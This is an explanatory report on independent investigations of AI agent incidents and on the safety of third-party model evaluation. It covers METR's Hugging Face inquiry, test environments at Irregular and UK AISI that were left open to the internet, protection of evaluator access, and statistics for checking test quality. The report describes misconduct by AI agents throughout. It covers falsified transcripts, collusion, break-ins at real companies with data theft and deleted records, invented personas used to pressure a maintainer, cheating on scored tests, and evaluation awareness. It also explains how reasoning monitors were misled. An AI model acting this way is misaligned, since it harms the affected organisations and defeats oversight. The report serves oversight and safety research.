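The extra visits changed the findings. The team learned only on the third that agents had falsified parts of their own records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. If the inquiry had lasted only two days, the team would have published without knowing this and would have relied on transcripts from a minority of the attackers.

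Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, but they made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to describe events in the attackers' favour. For example, when an attacking agent had sent Hugging Face malicious code under a harmless label, the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

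GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. The researchers checked what they could by hand. They think a person given enough time would have made few of these mistakes, but they had six days and would have left most of the evidence unread without AI analysts. A model from another company would have had no part in the attack, but using one would have required OpenAI to send its confidential records to a competitor.

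OpenAI could cut any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. For the most part, the two sides agreed on wording to show where OpenAI had made cuts. According to a statement on the front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR paraphrased others. After several rounds of comments from OpenAI, the team corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

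### What the inquiry established

The report is most reliable on the scale of the attack and who took part. The researchers had the messages themselves, and their sampling check showed that few message authors were missing. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents cooperated extensively. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gathered information for the group even though doing so ruined their own chances of passing the test.

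The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker, but it changed the public account. According to early reports, the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. The researchers had no time to check these judgments carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

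Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered it. The researchers also found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries. These entries were all small, obvious tests of falsification, which the agents meant to use to fool the scorer. Better forgeries would be harder to find, so METR can't rule them out.

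The inquiry did not establish why the models behaved this way. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI cut some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers also could not question that model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it left the researchers without the most important source of evidence. OpenAI kept the weights, so a later inquiry could still run the model with safeguards in place.

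The outsiders also did not assess OpenAI's own conduct. Their terms excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. Everything the public knows about the warning of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, which admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. METR thinks one set of them would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. METR and Redwood could not check OpenAI's report because they did not see it before both reports came out on 26 August.

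A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with control over its own report and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The comparison is fair when applied to the agreed questions, since an air-crash inquiry that could not ask how the airline responded to earlier warnings would leave out much of what matters. But OpenAI had no duty to allow any outside investigation, and it gave the researchers more data each time they showed that their data was incomplete.

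### METR's proposal and the Anthropic inquiry

METR had published its own proposal for how incidents should be investigated on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

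Such an inquiry would first establish what the agents did, which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and finding out whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

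Six of the seven questions at OpenAI came from the part about what happened. The table compares the access METR proposed with what it got.

| Proposed access | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
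| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This would be the most convincing evidence of a cause, but retraining a large model is expensive, and a developer would probably agree to it only for a small model or a short stage of training.

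METR accepts that a full inquiry takes time and suggests that a narrower one could come first, to give the public and other interested parties the basic facts. The Hugging Face report, which appeared six weeks after the attack, did this fairly well, but no deeper inquiry into the cause has followed in public.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September 2026, is closer to the proposal. It covers the incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR can therefore look for a broader pattern of misbehaviour, which the terms at OpenAI ruled out.

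Preparations for the inquiry uncovered a fourth break-in. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it came across a batch that the search had missed, SecurityWeek reports. The batch contained a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own staff found it, but they might not have looked again if METR had not been about to check.

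If the eight weeks started in September, they ended in November. METR's public list of updates included no report on the inquiry by 23 November. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this absence is only weak evidence that METR had not published one.

### Whether volunteers can respond

The outside helpers in these cases were security firms and researchers the companies had invited. In ordinary computer security, volunteers also help, mainly at organisations that can't afford a security firm.

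Several American states run civilian cyber corps, groups of vetted professionals who help local governments, schools and utilities after a cyberattack. Michigan set up one of the earliest in 2013. At first its members could act only after the governor had declared an emergency, but the state changed the law in 2017 so that they could help with smaller incidents. Ohio places its volunteers under the same command as its National Guard, which makes clear who gives them orders, and pays them when it calls them up.

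DEF CON Franklin, which organisers of the DEF CON hacker convention launched in 2024, sends volunteers to small water utilities. Their work is mostly preventive, such as replacing default passwords and listing the equipment connected to the network. In its first year the project attracted hundreds of volunteers but placed them with only a handful of utilities in four states. Placing volunteers was evidently harder than finding them. Somebody has to vet each one, and the manager of a small waterworks has to trust a hacker they don't know with the controls.

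The same problem would be much worse for volunteers at a frontier developer. OpenAI took weeks to give three well-known researchers a nearly complete set of transcripts, and it seems very unlikely to give a volunteer corps administrator access in the middle of an attack. The editors of incident databases may be AI's closest equivalent to such a corps, but they record incidents and don't help anyone respond to them.

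Volunteers could do more for the victims. A small company whose systems an agent has entered needs much the same help as after any other break-in. Someone has to fix the vulnerability, change the passwords and find out what the intruder took. The state corps already do this kind of work. They would also need tools such as a capable model with public weights that they can run themselves, because Hugging Face had trouble with commercial ones. The developer would need to tell them promptly what its agents had done on the victim's machines.

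## Keeping outside tests from doing harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself. In the same year, models also attacked real people and organisations during tests that outside evaluators had built or were running.

An outside hacking test can be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model because the developer switches off the classifiers that normally block attacks, to measure how well the model can hack, and the tester tells the model to attack something. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test by the security firm Irregular. The firm tells the model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal, which is sometimes impossible. Tests can run for up to 72 hours, according to Calcalist, and testers run thousands of them, so even rare accidents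 will eventually happen.

The test may also run on somebody else's computers. The developer can't easily see how the tester has set them up, and each side may assume the other is watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's work on monitoring its agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but usually only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

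### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a company of about 45 people in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks for models to attack. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited Irregular's tests in the safety documents for several models, and that Anthropic and the UK government were using the company's framework for assessing hacking risks.

The simulated networks should have had no connection to the internet, but some of them did. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when the news about Hugging Face led it to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed ended in a break-in. In each case, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access and did not limit where it could look for the hidden information it had to find.

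In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that Irregular had named after a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into that instead. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

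In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen login details to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. In the January incident that Anthropic found later, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

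At first Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, because Claude had kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated. By September the company no longer took those statements at face value. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't count on a model to detect that it has left the test and stop.

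Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one two days later. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also had a fictional target with a real website's name. The model broke into the real website, then found and used login details. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but its audit was unfinished. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Irregular told Meta that one of Meta's models had done something similar, and Meta was still investigating in August.

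ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. Irregular would not tell Martin (2026) whether the fault had affected any other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), which left open whether Google's tests had gone wrong in the same way.

Irregular published its own account on 14 August but did not give the total number of incidents. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "marketing spin". Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional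 scenario. Both descriptions could be true if the scenarios shared a configuration, but customers would then need to know what else had used it.

In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that his firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and that it corrected the problem the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). But no one noticed that something was wrong until about six months after the January incident.

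### An unstated limit at UK AISI

In a test where AI agents tried to break into a simulated network, UK AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

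On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran. UK AISI told OpenAI that its model was involved on 3 August, six days after the alarm.

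The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI had thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions. It had also accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

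### Two different failures of arrangement

| | Irregular's tests | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the testers told the agents | That they had no access | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts | UK AISI's general security monitoring |
| Time from the first known incident to discovery | About six months | About three days |

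Irregular's boundary was broken, and a technician could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test. The same check would have raised no concern at UK AISI, where the connection was working as intended. UK AISI needed to decide beforehand what the agents could do online, tell the agents, and block or watch for everything else.

Telling the agents their limits is the easiest of these measures, but it isn't enough. Anthropic built a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the limits stated in the instructions. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The models may behave differently on the real internet, but a tester who relies on written limits alone is taking a large risk with any of the three.

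Hard or impossible tasks contributed to both failures. Several of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the simulated target. Some of UK AISI's instructions contained errors that led agents to think they could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed, so better-designed tasks would have prevented only some of the violations.

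### One contractor for several developers

In August 2026, Semafor ran the headline *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*. The pressure came from three rival developers having depended on the same small firm. Sharing a contractor changes the pattern of accidents more than their average number.

Suppose four developers each hire a different testing firm, and each firm has a 5 per cent chance in any year of leaving a test open to the internet. On average, the fault affects 0.2 developers a year, and the chance that it affects all four in the same year is about one in 160,000. If all four hire the same firm, the average is still 0.2, but the chance that all four are affected at once rises to 5 per cent. An experienced firm may make fewer mistakes than four new ones, which is a good reason to share it, but when it does make a mistake, the industry has no unaffected tester to turn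 to.

A shared contractor can also pass a warning from one client to others. OpenAI and Meta learned about their incidents within days of Anthropic's search, and might not have looked otherwise. But only Irregular, the contractor, could see the whole pattern across its clients, and a firm that keeps each client's secrets has a reason, and perhaps a duty, not to describe it.

UK AISI's test exposed a less obvious danger of having one tester for many models, which is that agents can use what other agents leave behind. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. This was useful to learn, because neither developer could have found it by testing its own model alone. But a tester that runs rival models needs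 to keep them apart unless it means to study how they interact.

SC Media's commentary proposes that contracts should cover the tester's equipment as well as the individual test. A tester that finds a fault three months after a test should be able to tell each customer which runs the fault affected. To do that, it must record which version and configuration of the environment each run used, and who approved it. If Irregular and Anthropic had kept such a record, Anthropic might not have missed the January incident in its first search.

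### New rules for testers

OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles outside tests. The review was to cover which tests count as high-risk, how OpenAI and the tester agree on scope, and when a tester may have internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also set expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring, when to stop a test, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. These are the right subjects, but the announcement contained no rules yet.

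According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also introduced monitoring tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Similar tools could help with outside tests. Testers usually reach an unreleased model through the developer's servers, so the developer can often watch what the model writes even without seeing the tester's network.

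Anthropic halted external hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to those rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model. The tester must verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. The tester must also have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. During the real test, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model does something the test doesn't allow.

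Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence was false in Irregular's tests, and it gave Claude a reason to treat whatever it reached as part of the simulation. The first still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

When Anthropic tried its monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which checks the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. This supports the rule that testers should also monitor actions and network traffic. But Anthropic relies on its partners to follow these rules, and it had previously relied on Irregular to keep the environment closed.

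UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months while it tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The British government couldn't run its most demanding hacking tests during the pause, so poor containment also deprives the public of some of the information that tests are meant to provide.

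Irregular promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular's August account described the paper as still to come, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. There was no public sign of it by late November. The paper would be valuable because Irregular knows better than anyone how the fault went unnoticed, but its customers and reputation give it reasons to say little about this.

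### Protecting the developer's secrets

Containment stops the model from getting out of a test. Developers also worry about what an evaluator, or a thief who breaks into the evaluator's computer, could take. Skill at one kind of protection doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Irregular, for example, had written a paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights from theft before its tests went wrong.

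*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, tries to map the risks of outside access. It draws on three workshops and 39 experts in all. Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Google supported the work and has an obvious interest in how much access evaluators get, though the ratings don't all support restricting it. Part of the matrix looks like this.

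| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | None given | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | None given | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the developer's test data and results | None given | Low | Medium | High |

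Even an evaluator who can only ask the model questions poses some risk, because someone who stole her password could train an imitation of the model on thousands of its answers. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Almost every other risk gets worse when logins are stolen or accounts stay open after the work ends.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues warn that some of the threats are hypothetical. They chose to focus on what people might do with access and largely left aside misbehaviour by the model itself. The row for tools and network access has no rating under "weaponisation", their term for using a model to cause real harm. The paper appeared in May, two months before the discovery that models with network access had attacked real organisations. A developer that used the matrix to plan a hacking test would need to add that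 risk.

Hurel and colleagues list, among other remedies, two that let evaluators look closely at a model without taking a copy. One is a no-export environment, a system that evaluators can work on but can't remove files from. The other is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects the data inside it even from other software on the same machine. These measures are meant to prevent leaks like the one in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

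Logins can expire automatically, developers can log each session, and both sides can agree on how quickly to report a breach. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before getting access.

### METR's precautions

METR has published an account of its precautions, accurate as of February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Each unreleased model gets a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers. Staff avoid naming the developer even when both people in a conversation know who it is.

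METR trains new employees individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. It warns them about small giveaways, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet on a public prediction market. Denying that METR has access to a model can also be a giveaway, because people may then infer that it does have access when an employee declines to answer. METR checks applicants' backgrounds and references, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has outside experts advise on its security. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time but didn't test whether they work over several months.

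Someone stole METR's access key in the summer despite these precautions, but the key gave access only to public models. Limiting what each key can access makes thefts less harmful, though it won't stop them.

### Depth of access against exposure

Deeper access to a model lets an evaluator find out more, but it also increases what a thief or a careless mistake could expose. Expiring logins, hardware keys and a list of approved internet addresses reduce that exposure and hardly affect what she can learn. Remote access to the model's internals could even let a developer show her more.

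Other precautions reduce exposure but also make the evaluation worse. A shorter visit leaves less time for both theft and testing. If only three people at METR may see a model's answers, fewer colleagues can spot their mistakes. An agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker would, so a developer could underestimate the danger. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic has said it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

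A developer could avoid many of these problems by hosting the whole test itself. It could keep its secrets on its own computers and monitor the model throughout. But it would also see the evaluator's questions and methods and might train its next model to do well on them. An enclave could in principle hide the questions from the developer, but if it also hid the model's actions, the developer again couldn't see a test going wrong.

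## Checking the quality of outside work

An evaluator can be wrong about the model even if she keeps the test safely contained and publishes without interference. She may report a flaw that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Developers catch false reports fairly easily, but a missed flaw can stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

### False reports and missed flaws

Suppose a tester reports that a message hidden in a return form makes the shop's agent reveal a customer's address. The shop can easily check this by rerunning the message, as companies do when they triage bounty reports.

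If the tester reports that she found nothing, the shop has much less to check. Her 500 failed messages will probably fail again, which confirms that she sent them but doesn't show whether a different message would have worked. To check her conclusion, the shop would have to pay somebody to repeat the search, at roughly the original price. Testers also have less chance to learn from missed flaws than from false reports, because they find out about a false report quickly but may never hear about a flaw they missed.

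Rerunning old attacks can show whether known flaws remain, but finding new ones takes a new search. OpenAI, for example, tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer worked.

### Estimating what nobody found

When testers find no failures, a simple calculation can estimate how high the failure rate might still be. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of trials, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent.

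If a very large shop's agent has a million conversations a day, a leak rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 leaks a day. The shop would need 300,000 trials without a leak to bring the upper bound down to ten leaks a day.

The other calculation, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count wild animals. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). The two teams found 25 different flaws, so about five have not been found.

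With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the teams had both found eight of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 37 or 38, with ten or eleven unseen. If they had both found 12 of the same flaws, it would be 25, with two unseen.

Both calculations assume more independence between trials than AI testing usually provides. A tester might write ten messages and reword each one 30 times to get her 300 trials. If all versions of a message succeed or fail together, she has in effect run ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

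Shared methods distort capture-recapture in a similar way. Suppose the agent has 60 flaws, 30 of which appear only in Polish, and both teams test in English. They could find 20 and 15 flaws, with ten in common, and the estimate would still be 30. Teams that start from the same published attacks will have this problem, so a large overlap may only mean that they used similar methods.

Repairs can instead make the estimate too high. If the shop fixes ten of the first team's 20 flaws before the second team starts, the second team can't rediscover them. Suppose there were 30 flaws at the start and the second team finds half of the remaining 20, including five from the first team's list. The estimate rises to 40, although the agent has become safer. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, which is difficult when a single template succeeds in many settings, as in Gray Swan's contest.

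An attacker who adapts undermines both calculations, because he uses each refusal to choose his next attempt. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, the Muse Spark model resisted single prompts about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But an attacking model that adapted to the answers over several turns succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark and 37.6 per cent against GPT-5.4. A tester who tried only single prompts would have thought the two about equally robust.

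### Planted flaws, second teams and raters

A developer can measure a testing team's skill by planting flaws. For example, it could add 20 flaws to a copy of its agent without telling the testers. If they find 14, they are catching about 70 per cent of such flaws, so finding 21 real flaws would suggest there are about 30 in total. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about.

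Planting known problems also works for checking people or programs that read records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, the investigators could have mixed in a few dozen transcripts with known deceptions and counted how many the AI analysts reported.

A second team costs more but may find kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. METR's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors found weaknesses that the developers' own checks had evidently missed. The second team may need to repeat only a random sample of the work, as in the back-checks of Gujarat's pollution auditors, if the first team can't predict which part it will check.

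When people have to judge whether answers are harmful, two of them can rate the same answers separately. The share of answers they agree on is misleading when problems are rare. Suppose two raters each flag ten of 100 answers, with five in common. They agree on 90 answers, but two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here it is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, which is only moderate. Even with a perfect kappa of 1, both raters could be making the same mistake.

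### What an evaluation report has to state

An outsider can't do most of these checks if the report omits how the evaluators tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what a report should include.

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test estimates what a model can do, tests its safeguards or compares it with other models |
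| Tested system | The model, its settings, tools and safeguards |
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps |
| Budget | The tokens, attempts, time and money the evaluators allowed |
| Elicitation | What the evaluators did to bring out the model's best performance |
| Validity checks | How they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance |

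The harness and the token budget can change a result considerably. A model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress but not in a simpler one. In UK AISI's hacking tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a score a lower bound.

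This advice comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing. Some of it goes against the company's commercial interest, since stronger elicitation makes a model look more dangerous. But OpenAI also warns that a test of safeguards with too large a budget could overstate a problem, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, and its list of what to report leaves out who paid the evaluators and who could edit their report.

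The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, fills some of these gaps. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it follows the standard by disclosing its funding and other possible conflicts of interest, which versions of a model it could test, and whether that access was enough. It keeps control of its analysis. Developers can ask it to redact confidential information but not unfavourable results, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

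SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra shows the value of such disclosures. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's list covers how much time the model gets but not how much the evaluators get.

SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the tasks it shares. A much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that the model was trained on the shared ones. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores so that they can't train a model to do well on particular questions. It publishes corrections when it finds mistakes.

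An outside evaluator cannot verify some facts for itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version that was "stated to be" representative of the one OpenAI would launch. SecureBio had several versions but evidently had to rely on OpenAI to identify them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on auditing by Brundage and colleagues, wants audit reports to follow a common structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It also wants auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to make their procedures reproducible where they can. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Their proposal is for audits of whole companies, so it gives less technical detail about individual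 tests than OpenAI's guidance does.

A more detailed standard already exists for chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with that standard and found large gaps. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. These are developers' reports on their own models, so they can't show how well outside evaluators do, but outsiders who want to repeat a developer's test have to start from them.

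Governments are working on standards too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, which are the areas where evaluators most need help.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

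METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

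METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The differences are so large partly because METR has few long tasks. Suppose a model honestly completes nearly everything up to eight hours and cheats on every longer task. If the cheating counts as failure, its horizon is around eight hours. If the cheating counts as success, the model passes everything and its horizon lies beyond the longest task, where METR can only extrapolate. If METR discards the cheating, it has no data on where the model starts to fail. The upper end of METR's middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

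None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes up skill at the task with skill at fooling the scorer. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest.

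Scoring mattered less with earlier models. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.4, removing the cheating cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about six, according to OpenAI's guidance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

METR's summary does well on the hardest item in that guidance. It explains what METR counted as cheating and gives the result under each rule. It also identifies the versions METR tested and the harness, though it gives no budget. These details let readers see that the headline number was unreliable, but better reporting couldn't fix that. METR said it didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

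METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied much more on OpenAI's data and on past models than an outside test should.

### Evaluation awareness

Cheating often leaves visible traces, but a model that recognises it is being tested may simply behave better than usual. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is therefore harder to deal with. Apollo Research found more of it in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. The model often identified scenarios as alignment tests, named organisations such as Apollo in its reasoning, and gave the test as its reason for choosing the good action. Apollo's results were therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave with real users.

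Meta then used another model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 17.6 per cent of samples on public tests, compared with 1.0 per cent on Meta's unpublished tests. Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic. Either explanation supports using private tests, although Apollo's tests were also internal.

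Meta then checked whether the model behaved differently when it showed suspicion, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 tests. The 20 include tests in which the model showed no suspicion, and Meta made the direct comparison in about ten. One of the three checks whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. Muse Spark did so correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when it voiced suspicion and about 57 per cent when it didn't. It voiced suspicion in only 8.5 per cent of samples, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about two percentage points.

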